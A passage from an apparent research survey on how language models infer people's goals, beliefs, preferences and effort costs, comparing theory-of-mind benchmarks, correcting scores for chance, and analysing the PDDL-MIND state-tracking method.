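| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| | Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
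| | GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| Yi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 57.8 | 31.1 | 37.0 |
| | Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 48.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 64.0 |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3 | 53.3 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |

GPT-4o's belief score ranges from 57.8% to 85.3% across three papers, but in each paper it scored 27 or 28 points higher on beliefs than on social goals. So the difference between two scores from the same paper can be much more stable than the scores themselves. GPT-5.4's results also depend on the set-up. It averaged 85.4% over the three types in Liao and colleagues' test, but 75.7% when Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) gave it only text in *UserHarness*.

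Kimi-K2 is the only model in the table that scored higher on social goals than on beliefs. Yi and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 90 questions of each type, which would make its lead only three questions. That lead is far too small to show that Kimi-K2 is better at inferring social goals than beliefs, but its scores do show that not all models have GPT-4o's large gap.

Shi and colleagues think models have the most difficulty with people who mislead others. In a question like Jessica's, Gemini 1.5 Pro decided that she was helping because she answered someone who asked where the beer was, even though she sent him to a fridge that had none. Shi and colleagues balanced the correct answers between helping and hindering, so a model that always mistook hindering for helping would get about half of the social-goal questions right. Most models also coped with belief questions when the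 speaker was supposed to be helping but struggled when she was supposed to be hindering. A low social-goal score may therefore reflect trouble with deception, which would also affect belief scores, more than trouble with goals.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether a model is worse at inferring goals or beliefs, a tester has to keep everything else about the questions the same. Neither benchmark does this completely.

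| Condition | EgoToM | MuMA-ToM (beliefs and social goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of options | No, three for goals and four for beliefs | Yes, three for both |
| Wrong options equally close to the right one | No, only the wrong beliefs had to fit the true goal | Uncertain, because places and motives are hard to compare |
| Answers equally specific | No, an activity compared with a detail of it | Uncertain, for the same reason |
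| Same information supplied | Mostly, but the belief options hint at the goal | Yes, each question fixes the other mental state |
| Human scores on the same questions | Only for 225 questions and four people | Only for 90 questions and 18 people |

Veerabadran and colleagues tested how much the similarity of the options affects scores by writing two sets of wrong goals for the same videos. If the true goal is to search for how to train a dog to sit, one similar wrong goal is to search for cheerful videos, such as dog videos, and one dissimilar wrong goal is to add chicken to a shopping list. People scored 97% with the dissimilar options and 93% with the similar ones, while the best model scored 91% and 84%. Even the "similar" goals are quite far apart, and the wrong beliefs in EgoToM are probably much closer to the right ones. Similarity could therefore lower scores there by much more than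 seven points.

Differences in specificity are easy to overlook because a vague answer and a precise one can both be correct. The goal "to sew a piece of cloth" covers half an hour of activity, while the belief "the thread is too thick for the needle's eye" covers a few seconds. To make the goal question equally specific, a tester could ask what the woman is trying to do with the scissors and offer "trim the thread", "cut the cloth" and "open a packet of needles" as answers.

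Goal questions and belief questions should also supply the same information, which they don't in MMToM-QA. EgoToM's questions state neither the goal nor the belief. But all four answer options for a belief question fit the true goal, so a model can often use them to guess what the person is doing without watching the video.

People need to answer the same questions as the models because the goal questions may be harder than the belief questions, or the reverse. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4 scored five points lower on social goals than on beliefs, but so did people. It was between 9 and 10 points behind them on both, so its lower score on social goals is no evidence of a particular weakness there. In the same paper, GPT-4o was 14 points behind people on beliefs and 37 points behind on social goals, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain why it was further behind on social goals.

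A matched pair of questions is not hard to write. Suppose a woman walks past an apple on the counter, opens the fridge, sees some juice, closes the door and heads for a cabinet. The goal question is whether she wants the apple, the juice or some wine. The belief question is whether she thinks the thing she wants is on the counter, in the fridge or in the cabinet. Each question has three short options and contains no information about the other mental state. In each question, her walking past the counter rules out one wrong option and her closing the fridge rules out the other. A model could still answer correctly by picking the unseen object and the place she is walking towards, so the tester would also need scenes in which those shortcuts fail.

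### How to correct for chance

When the numbers of options differ, a tester can at least allow for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to some share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a probability c of being right each time. Its score will be k + (1 − k) × c. Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (score − c) ÷ (1 − c)

After correcting for guessing, a model that only guesses scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, however many options each question has. Guessing gets 33.3% on EgoToM's goal questions, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's 86.0% becomes (86.0 − 33.3) ÷ (100 − 33.3), or 79%. Guessing gets 25% on the belief questions, so the model's 46.7% becomes (46.7 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 29%.

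| Questions | Model | Model's score | Corrected | People's score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoToM goals | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 79 | 88 | 82 |
| EgoToM beliefs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7 | 29 | 72 | 63 |
| MuMA-ToM social goals | GPT-5.4 | 84.7 | 77 | 94.4 | 92 |
| MuMA-ToM beliefs | GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 85 | 98.9 | 98 |

On EgoToM, the correction widens the gap between Gemini's goal and belief scores from 39 points to 50, even though the goal questions have fewer options and are easier to guess. The belief score is so close to chance that guessing could account for a large part of it. On MuMA-ToM, both question types have the same number of options, so the correction enlarges the differences without changing the order, and GPT-5.4 is still about equally far behind people on both.

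Correcting for chance matters most when comparing tests with different numbers of options. OpenAI's o1 got 60.2% of MMToM-QA's two-option goal questions right, while Gemini got 46.7% of EgoToM's belief questions right. After the correction, o1 scores 20% and Gemini scores 29%.

### What the correction cannot repair

The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, but some wrong options are easy to rule out. If Gemini could always reject one of the two wrong goals in EgoToM, it would be guessing between two options, so c would be 50% and its corrected score would be 72% instead of 79%.

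MuMA-ToM may have the same problem. Its correct answers are balanced between helping and hindering, so "indifferent" appears never to be right. A model that never chooses "indifferent" would get half of the social-goal questions right by guessing. If Kimi-K2 chooses among all three options on both kinds of question, its corrected scores are 50% on social goals and 45% on beliefs. If it never chooses "indifferent", its corrected social-goal score falls to 33%, below its belief score.

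Models can also answer some questions from general knowledge, without seeing the scene. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B the questions without any video or text. They shuffled the options three times and dropped a question if either model got it right every time. Without context, GPT-4 Turbo scores only 15% on the remaining goal questions and 18% on the remaining belief questions, well below chance.

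The screening worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B, which took no part in it. This model gets 36% of the belief questions right with no context and only 40% when it reads everything the wearer has done. The usual correction turns that 40% into 20%, which suggests that the model has learned something from the wearer's actions. Using its no-context score of 36% as c gives only 6%. On goals, its score rises from 35% without context to 80% with context, and the corrected score is about 70% whichever baseline the tester uses. A tester should therefore run each model without the scene and report that score separately for goals and beliefs.

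A model that follows a wrong rule breaks the assumption in the opposite direction. GPT-4V's score of 4% on one type of goal question in MMToM-QA becomes −92%, which can't be the share of answers it knows.

The correction also can't make up for differences in how close or specific the options are. Both versions of Veerabadran and colleagues' questions had four options, so c was 25% for each. The videos and the true goals were also the same, but the best model's corrected score was 88% with dissimilar wrong goals and 79% with similar ones. Only rewriting the options can remove a difference like that.

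## How to test for strength of preference and cost of effort

Goal questions are about which object someone is after, and preference questions are about how much she wants it and what she would give up to get it. A model could answer every goal question in MMToM-QA correctly and still be unable to tell whether a woman looking in a cabinet for wine would cross town for it or only cross the room. To judge that, an observer has to consider how much effort her actions take and what she sacrifices by taking them.

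### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people explain one another's choices by assuming that a person chooses the plan with the highest utility, which is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of the actions it requires. If every plan's cost exceeds its reward, the person does nothing. An observer who assumes this can work backwards from a choice to the rewards and costs behind it. This is inverse planning again, except that the observer infers the size of the reward and the cost as well as the person's goal.

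Suppose an observer thinks a woman is equally likely to value a bottle of wine at any whole number of units from 1 to 10. The observer's average estimate is 5.5. The woman fetches the wine only if it is worth more to her than the effort of the trip.

| Where the wine is | Cost of fetching it | What it may be worth if she fetches it | What it may be worth if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cabinet beside her | 1 | 2 to 10 (average 6) | 1 |
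| In a cellar four floors down | 7 | 8 to 10 (average 9) | 1 to 7 (average 4) |

If she takes the wine from the cabinet, the estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6, but if she fetches it from the cellar, the estimate rises to 9. If she stays where she is, the estimate changes more when the wine is close, because ignoring wine within arm's reach shows that she cares very little for it, while almost anyone might decline to climb four flights of stairs. Real people choose less consistently than this, so Jara-Ettinger and colleagues add random error with the same exponential rule as in inverse planning, which makes the cut-offs gradual.

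The same arithmetic works for a choice between two things. If she chooses wine that takes 5 units of effort to reach over an apple that takes 1, she must value the wine over 4 units more than the apple. If the two swap places and she still chooses the wine, she could value the apple up to 4 units more than the wine.

### What people do with costs

Five-year-olds reason this way. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said he preferred crackers. He took each snack once, so if they had only counted his choices, they would have thought he liked both equally.

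Costs also vary from person to person. In a second experiment, one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. The experimenter asked which puppet couldn't climb. Neither had tried to, but the children picked the one who preferred crackers because only he had a reason to climb.

A choice depends on the reward and cost the person expects, so beliefs matter here too. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one puppet then said "yuck". The children worked out that this puppet had never seen the fruits before. Similarly, a woman who sets off for the cellar thinking it is next door shows much less desire for wine than one who knows about the stairs.

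An earlier paper, also called *The naïve utility calculus*, found that a model that inferred costs and rewards together fitted people's judgments better than models that inferred only goals. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to awkwardness. For example, two people at a food truck share a burrito by biting from the same end, when they could have fetched a knife. In an experiment with 481 people and 16 such stories, participants inferred a stronger desire for the food when the pair had a formal relationship than when they were close. When a pair didn't share, participants took this as stronger evidence that they didn't want the food if they were close. A model that added social discomfort to physical effort correlated at 0.99 with participants' changes of opinion, while a model with physical effort alone produced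 nearly the same result for every relationship.

That study used a language model only to list what the pair could have done instead and to score each option for effort and risk. The inferences came from a separate probabilistic calculation, so the result doesn't show whether a language model could make them alone.

Testers need to plan for a weakness in the subtraction, which is that some people enjoy the effort. For someone who likes climbing stairs, the trip is part of the reward. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think observers assume by default that effort is a drawback and the outcome is rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that one fails.

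### Astronauts and care packages

Psychologists can test these inferences with pictures. In one set, an astronaut crosses a planet to reach a base and can pick up care packages on the way. The planet has two or more kinds of terrain, in different colours. If she goes around the pink terrain, it is probably hard to cross, and if she makes a detour to collect the white package, she probably values it. People look at her path and rate how hard each terrain is to cross and how much she values each package.

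In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) gave 47 of these pictures to multimodal models. The later version of their paper covers GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three smaller open models (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2). They compared the models' ratings with people's average ratings using regression coefficients, where 0 means no relation.

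All the relations were weak, with coefficients from −0.24 to 0.16 for costs and from −0.02 to 0.39 for rewards. For costs, the models' ratings accounted for at most 4% of the variation in people's ratings. Fuyu and LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave the same number every time for one of the two kinds of question, so they had no coefficient there.

Some of GPT-4V's answers were sensible. In one picture, it gave a reward of 0 to a package the astronaut had ignored. But it also rated the two terrains as equally costly, although she had gone out of her way to avoid one. In another picture, she crossed the terrain on the left and collected the package there, but GPT-4V rated that package 2 and the one she left behind 7.

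Trouble reading the images could explain much of this. Most of the models other than GPT-4V struggled even to count the packages, and a model can't infer what a package is worth if it can't see it. GPT-4V could count them, so its errors are better evidence of a problem with inference, though it may still have misread the path. A tester could separate perception errors from inference errors by describing the route in words ("she walks three squares around the pink area, which she could have crossed in one") and asking the same questions again.

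The instructions also changed the results a lot. The next table shows the correlation between GPT-4V's ratings and people's under four versions of the instructions. The standard description was about astronauts and alien planets, and the simplified one was about squares on a grid. A dash means the correlation couldn't be calculated because the model gave nearly the same rating each time.

| Description | Form of answer | Costs | Rewards |
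|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A number only | – | – |
| Simplified | A number only | – | 0.41 |
| Standard | Step-by-step reasoning | −0.30 | 0.51 |
| Simplified | Step-by-step reasoning | −0.16 | 0.01 |

With step-by-step reasoning, changing how the same pictures were described lowered the correlation for rewards from 0.51 to 0.01. A single correlation from this task therefore reflects both the model and the prompt. Still, GPT-4V did better on rewards than on costs in every version that produced correlations for both. An observer has to infer the cost of a terrain from the shape of a route, but can often infer a package's reward just from whether the agent picked it up.

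### Predicting what people choose

Testers can avoid pictures by using choices between gambles. Many people would take a certain $45 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. Under the classic definition, a rational choice is the option with the higher average payoff, called its expected value. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely and to seek it when a gain is very unlikely, as with lottery tickets.

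In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B and 70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to predict such choices. They used 9,831 problems from the choices13k collection, in which at least 15 people had answered each problem.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o thus predicted that people would hardly ever depart from the rule. Its predictions still correlated somewhat better with people's choices (0.61) than the rule did, so they were not based on expected value alone.

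Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the rule, and its answers were consistent with it sometimes ignoring the probabilities completely. Reasoning made its predictions much more rational but only slightly more accurate, raising that correlation to 0.93 and its agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.64.

Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked the models to predict a single person's choice or the proportion of people who would choose each option. The second question matters because a model that always makes the best guess about a single person will look more decisive than people are. If 60% of people take the gamble, for example, "the gamble" is the best guess about any one of them. When Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o that monkeys were making the choices, its predictions became less rational and closer to what the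 people had chosen.

### Inferring what someone likes from what they choose

Liu and colleagues then tested the inference in the other direction, using an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues ran on people in 2017. In the experiment, someone chooses one of several bags of sweets. There are five kinds of sweet, and the chosen bag always contains kind X. The observer sees 47 such choices and ranks them by how strongly each suggests that the person likes X.

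A choice is stronger evidence of a preference when the person turned down more to make it. Suppose someone always takes the bag of sweets she likes best, and an observer knows nothing else about her tastes. If her only option is X, the probability that X is her favourite of the five kinds of sweet stays at 20%. If she takes X over A, it rises to 40%, because half of all possible rankings put X above A, and X is at the top in two fifths of those. If she takes X when she could have had either A or B, it is 60%. Taking a single X over a bag containing both A and B is even stronger evidence, because she gave up two sweets for one.

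The experiment also had a version with electric shocks in place of sweets. Choosing one shock over two is weak evidence of which kind of shock someone minds least, since nearly everyone would rather have fewer. A model that has learned only that people who give up more for something want it more will get this version wrong.

GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues showed the models every possible pair and asked which choice was stronger evidence. They built each ranking by counting how many pairs each choice won. The table shows the correlations for these rankings and for the gamble predictions, all with step-by-step reasoning.

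| Model | Predicted gambles and the expected-value rule | Predicted gambles and people's real choices | Inferences about sweets and people's inferences | Inferences about shocks and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
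| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o ranked the choices of sweets almost exactly as people did when it reasoned step by step, but the correlation was 0.65 when it didn't. On shocks, its ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to the best rational model's (0.74), so it shared some of people's departures from that model. The original experiment may have been in the models' training data, but the paired questions and shuffled sweets would have made a remembered ranking hard to use.

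### How a model can be wrong about people and still agree with them

GPT-4o predicted people's choices fairly poorly but matched their inferences very well. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people also expect one another to be more rational than they are. If a person and a language model both overestimate how sensibly someone chooses, they will draw the same conclusions about that person. In Jern and colleagues' experiment, people's rankings of the sweets correlated at 0.98 with those of two rational models.

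Under the exponential rule for choices, an observer who overestimates how reliably people pick the better option will be too confident about what they prefer. Suppose a woman prefers either wine or juice by one unit, and an observer considers both equally likely. She takes the wine. If people pick the better of two such options 73% of the time (β = 1), the probability that she prefers wine is 0.73. An observer who thinks they pick it 92% of the time (β = 2.5) will put the probability at 0.92. After three choices of wine, the odds should be about 20 to 1, but this observer will put them at about 1,800 to 1. Two observers who make the same mistake will agree with each other, and both will be far too confident.

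The 0.97 figure is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because a ranking shows which choice is better evidence but not how much better. An observer who expects people to choose well 73% of the time may put the 47 choices in nearly the same order as one who expects 92%. The rankings show that GPT-4o draws the right kind of inference from what people give up, but the gambles are better evidence that it expects people to be more consistent than they are. To measure overconfidence, a tester has to ask the model for probabilities.

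A tester also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. If the model is meant to understand people as other people do, human inferences are the right standard, and GPT-4o did very well by it. If the model is meant to find out what someone really likes, the correct answers have to come from the chooser, who could, for example, rate every sweet in private beforehand. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models for these two purposes. The difference between inferred and actual preferences also limits how far a system can learn someone's values from behaviour.

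### Effort as a sign of desire

In the naïve utility calculus, the cost of an action depends on who does it. Carrying a heavy box is easy for a weightlifter and exhausting for almost everyone else, so doing it is evidence of a weaker desire in a weightlifter than in most other people.

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, tested whether models consider this. They described an invented game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort from 0% to 100%. The force each contestant exerts is their strength multiplied by their effort. The pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

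Suppose the box weighs 9. Anna has a strength of 10 and exerts 40% effort, and Ben has a strength of 4 and exerts 100%. Each contributes a force of 4, so they fail. Someone who judges by force will blame them equally, but someone who judges by effort will blame Anna because she was holding back.

A third way to judge is by what each could have done differently. Xiang and colleagues calculate this by trying every higher level of effort, in steps of one percentage point, while keeping the partner's effort fixed. Anna could have lifted the box with any effort of 50% or more, which covers 51 of the 60 higher levels, so her probability of changing the result is 0.85. Ben was already at full effort, so his is 0.

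The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 55 scenarios, in each of which two contestants had the same strength, the same effort or the same force. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame each contestant deserved for a failure or how much credit for a success. In a second experiment, the models decided how large a bonus to give each contestant, who hadn't known about the bonus while lifting. People's answers to the same questions came from earlier studies.

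When two contestants exerted the same force, all three models gave them similar ratings, but people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one. When two contestants made the same effort, people rated them alike, while the models mostly favoured the stronger one. The table shows how closely the two larger models' ratings matched people's ratings and how closely they matched force alone.

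| What the model rated | GPT-4o and people | GPT-4o and force | GPT-4 and people | GPT-4 and force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after failure | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Credit after success | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Bonus after failure | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Bonus after success | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The bonuses people gave contestants correlated with effort at 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes. Their judgments of blame and credit best fitted an average of the contestants' actual effort and what they could have done, with correlations of 0.92 for blame and 0.90 for credit.

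GPT-4's credit ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, but this alone doesn't establish that it judged as people do. Contestants who try harder usually exert more force, so a model that rates credit by force alone will often agree with people even though it ignores effort. The scenarios with equal force distinguish such a model from one that judges as people do. Force is also a poor explanation for GPT-4o's credit ratings, which matched people's ratings better than they matched force.

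Xiang and colleagues suggest that people reward effort partly because it signals a desire to contribute. If so, the models may have failed to infer that desire from effort. They may equally have inferred that Ben wanted to win more than Anna did and still rated by results, as many employers would. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations because the questions were about what contestants deserved. To test whether models infer desires, a tester should use the same scenarios and ask which contestant had the stronger desire to lift the box.

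### Whether newer models do the same

All three studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have repeated any of them with 2026 models. The astronaut results are probably the most outdated, because multimodal models now read pictures far better than GPT-4V did.

The closest newer evidence on gambles is about what models choose for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often, as a percentage, several models chose a gamble over a guaranteed amount.

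| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less | Both worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 2.6 | 27.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2 | 8.6 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9 | 5.6 | 26.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5 | 10.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 53.6 | 56.6 |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five models, took more than half of the bad gambles, while GPT-5.2 almost always followed expected value. The four newer models did prefer the certain amount when it equalled the gamble's expected value, which is a mild form of the caution people show. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

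A model can choose rationally for itself and still predict that people won't. In Liu and colleagues' study, though, GPT-4o's answers closely followed the expected-value rule both when it chose as if it were a participant (a correlation of 0.90) and when it predicted a participant's choices (0.94). In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models that played the part of people in business experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order, also came closer to the best decision than the real participants had. But those were older models such as GPT-4. Whether GPT-5.2 would predict that an ordinary person takes the $45 or the gamble is an open question, but it would be easy to test because the choices13k problems are already in text form.

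*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether models can tell choices that reveal a preference from choices that don't. Weighing reward against cost is meant to make that distinction. In one experiment, people had chosen one of two currencies in circumstances where the choice was no evidence that they liked it better. Models that chose afterwards strongly favoured the same currency (effect size 0.72), almost as much as when people really had preferred it (0.82), though less so when copying cost them more. Copying a choice isn't the same as inferring a preference from it, but the models responded nearly alike to both kinds of choice.

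### A test in words

The wine example can test this without pictures or gambles. The tester writes four versions of a story, in which the wine is in the cabinet or the cellar and the woman fetches it or doesn't. For each version, the tester asks the model to rate how much she wants wine from 0 to 10. The rating should be higher for the cellar than for the cabinet, whether or not she fetches the wine. With the effort levels and starting probabilities in the table above, the difference is 3 units both when she fetches it (9 against 6) and when she doesn't (4 against 1).

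A model could pass by giving a higher rating whenever a story mentions stairs. To rule this out, the tester needs a fifth version, in which the character is already going down to the cellar to look at the boiler and picks up a bottle there. The stairs are the same, but getting the wine takes almost no extra effort, so the rating should drop to about what it was for the cabinet. In a sixth version, she sets off for the cellar believing it is on the next floor down.

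None of the three studies tested belief inference in the same scenes, so they can't show whether strength of desire is harder for models to infer than belief. To compare the two, researchers can reverse the cellar story by giving the model the strength of her desire and asking how far away she thinks the bottle is. If she is only mildly fond of wine but sets off to get some, the model should infer that she thinks the bottle is close by.

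## How to find the cause of a wrong answer

Suppose a model reads that a woman opens a fridge with juice in it, closes the door and walks towards a cabinet. Asked whether she wants the juice or some wine, the model answers "the juice". It could have gone wrong in three ways. It may have misread the events, for example by putting the juice in the cabinet. It may have read every sentence correctly but lost track of the fact that she had already looked in the fridge. Or it may have correctly tracked that she saw the juice and left it, and still concluded that she wanted the juice.

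The model gives the same wrong answer in all three cases, so a tester can't find the cause from the score. Only the last case is clearly a failure to infer a goal. One way to tell the cases apart is to do part of the work for the model and see how much its score improves.

### Giving the model a checked record

Yi and colleagues built a method called PDDL-MIND for this purpose. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal language for describing planning problems. The method has four steps:

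1. The model translates the description of the home into a formal starting state, which lists the rooms and objects and where everything is.
2. The model translates the story into a list of formal actions, such as (open Karen fridge kitchen). It has to choose from seven kinds of action, including move, open, grab and tell.
3. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order. Each action has conditions. Karen can open the fridge, for instance, only if she is in the same room. If the conditions hold, the program updates the state, and if they don't, it skips the action. It also keeps a list of the objects she has seen. When she enters a room it adds whatever is in plain view, and when she opens a container it adds the contents.
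4. The model receives the checked actions, with Karen's location and her list of seen objects after each one, and answers the question.

The table shows scores on MMToM-QA with this help, and how far they are from the same model's unaided scores.

| Model | Goals (%) | Change in points | Beliefs (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | +42.2 | 91.0 | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0 | +37.5 | 92.7 | −0.6 |
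| Kimi-K2 | 68.7 | +26.7 | 80.3 | +9.7 |

Almost all of the improvement is on goals. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between belief and goal scores shrinks from 42 points to 5 or less. Both models also score higher on goals than people who read only the text (74.0%), but no one tested people with the record, which might have helped them too. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-4o's score rises by 61 points to 92.0% on social goals and by 31 points to 88.7% on beliefs.

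Yi and colleagues also tried an older method, Discrete World Models, in which the language model itself describes the changing state. On MMToM-QA's goal questions, GPT-4o scored 28.5% with this method, lower than its score with no help, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 7.5 points. To help reliably, then, a record of the state has to be accurate or contain the right information.

### Which step makes the difference

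Yi and colleagues ran two reduced versions with GPT-4o to find out which step matters. In one, the model got its own list of formal actions but no record from the program. In the other, it first had to invent the kinds of action and their rules. The table gives overall percentages on three tests. The third, FanToM, has questions about who knows what in conversations that people join and leave.

| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FanToM |
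|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents its own actions and rules | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| Fixed actions, no record from the program | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full PDDL-MIND | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |

Translating the story into fixed actions raised GPT-4o's average by 13 to 16 points on MMToM-QA, depending on how one weights goals and beliefs, and by 38 points on MuMA-ToM. The program's record added another 11 points on MMToM-QA and 9 on MuMA-ToM, so the translation helped more than the record on both. GPT-4o did the translating itself, so it could evidently read the events well enough when that was its only task.

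Yi and colleagues take the top row as evidence that models have trouble working out the rules of a simulated world. The two household tests are weak evidence for this, because the top row's scores are only 2.5 and 0.7 points below the middle row's. The 5-point difference on FanToM is better evidence.

The middle and bottom rows differ in two ways, because leaving out the program removes both the check that each action is possible and the list of what each person has seen. Either could account for the 11-point difference. The reduced versions also have only overall scores, so we don't know which step helped with goals.

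### Whether the record already contains part of the answer

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they read and track state unreliably, and much less because they reason poorly about minds. They suggest that test designers run PDDL-MIND on their own benchmarks. If it nearly solves one, that benchmark mostly measures reading and state tracking. This follows only if PDDL-MIND's record contains no reasoning about minds, and the prompts Yi and colleagues published give reasons to doubt that.

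A list of what Karen has seen already describes part of her mental state, since the ATOMS taxonomy counts percepts as one of its seven kinds of mental state. The final prompt's template has slots for the actions, the lists of seen objects and the question, but none for the description of the flat. The model therefore gets the flat roughly as Karen has seen it, without the contents of cabinets she hasn't opened. SimToM, an earlier prompting method, filters stories in the same way to help models take another person's perspective.

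This filtering makes both kinds of question easier. In the false-belief questions of MMToM-QA, a model can hardly answer with the container's real contents if the prompt doesn't mention them. In the goal questions, the right answer is usually the unseen object, which a model can find by checking which of the two options is missing from the list.

The record also removes doubt about what a person has noticed, because the program counts everything in plain view as seen. Without it, an observer who sees a woman walk past an apple has to consider whether she noticed it, and the worked examples of inverse planning showed how much the answer depends on that. In the terms of inverse planning, the program supplies her observation at every step and most of what the observer needs to work out her beliefs. The model still has to estimate the likelihood of her actions under each goal.

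Losing track of events is also a poor explanation for some of the errors. In questions like the one about Mary, who has just closed the cabinet containing the crisps, there is very little to remember, yet GPT-4 scored far below chance. It seems to have drawn the wrong conclusion from events it had followed. If a list headed "seen objects" corrects that error too, then PDDL-MIND's improvement comes from correcting reasoning errors as well as tracking errors.

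Yi and colleagues are probably right that most of the difficulty in MMToM-QA's goal questions is in keeping track of what someone has seen. Whether this counts as bookkeeping or theory of mind depends on the definition, and most psychologists would call it theory of mind. A tester could locate the difficulty more precisely by splitting the record into two versions. One would list where everything is after each action, without saying what anyone has seen, and the other would list only what the person has seen. If the first version helped as much as the second, the models' trouble would be with tracking the physical state.

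Yi and colleagues warn that their gains may come from how well their fixed actions fit these benchmarks rather than from a general improvement in theory of mind.

### The errors that remain

Yi and colleagues read 40 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave when using the full method, 20 from each household test. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 cases, while in the other 27 it was correct but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. The method got about 12% of questions wrong, so reasoning errors affected about 8% of all questions. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong answers caused by reasoning errors could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. The 13 cases with a faulty record combine misreading and losing track, so they don't show which is more common.

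In one of the 13, a man named David opens and closes a kitchen cabinet and is about to open another. When GPT-4o translated the description of the flat, it classified the first cabinet as a place, like a room. The program let David move to it and then stopped recording, because the later actions no longer met their conditions. GPT-4o then had to infer what he was looking for from a record that didn't show him looking inside anything. The program gave no warning, so testers who use this method should check for records that end early.

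In the example of a reasoning error, GPT-4o had to decide whether Karen, who saw crisps in a microwave and left them there, wanted the crisps or a remote control. The right answer is debatable. GPT-4o chose the crisps, and Yi and colleagues summarise its mistake as treating Karen's seeing the crisps and leaving them as a sign that she wanted them. But GPT-4o had correctly reasoned earlier that she might want something else.

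GPT-4o looked for evidence in favour of each option and found none for the remote control. Bayes' rule doesn't require any, because with only two options, anything that makes the crisps less likely makes the remote control more likely by the same amount. GPT-4o had evidence against the crisps but didn't count it in favour of the remote control.

The description of the flat puts one remote control on a bedroom table and another in a living-room cabinet, and Karen might have gone on to find either. But the record lists only what she saw in the kitchen, so only the answer option mentioned a remote control. Some of the 27 errors may therefore come from what the record leaves out.

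### Whether longer reasoning helps

If models reach wrong conclusions from correct records, giving them more time to reason might help. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. They used ToMBench, which emphasises beliefs, and two other tests. HiToM asks only about beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations between language models playing characters.

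Reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench and lower in every comparison on ToMATO, with mixed results on HiToM. Gong and colleagues report separate scores for beliefs and desires on two of the tests. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without extended reasoning, then the percentage with it.

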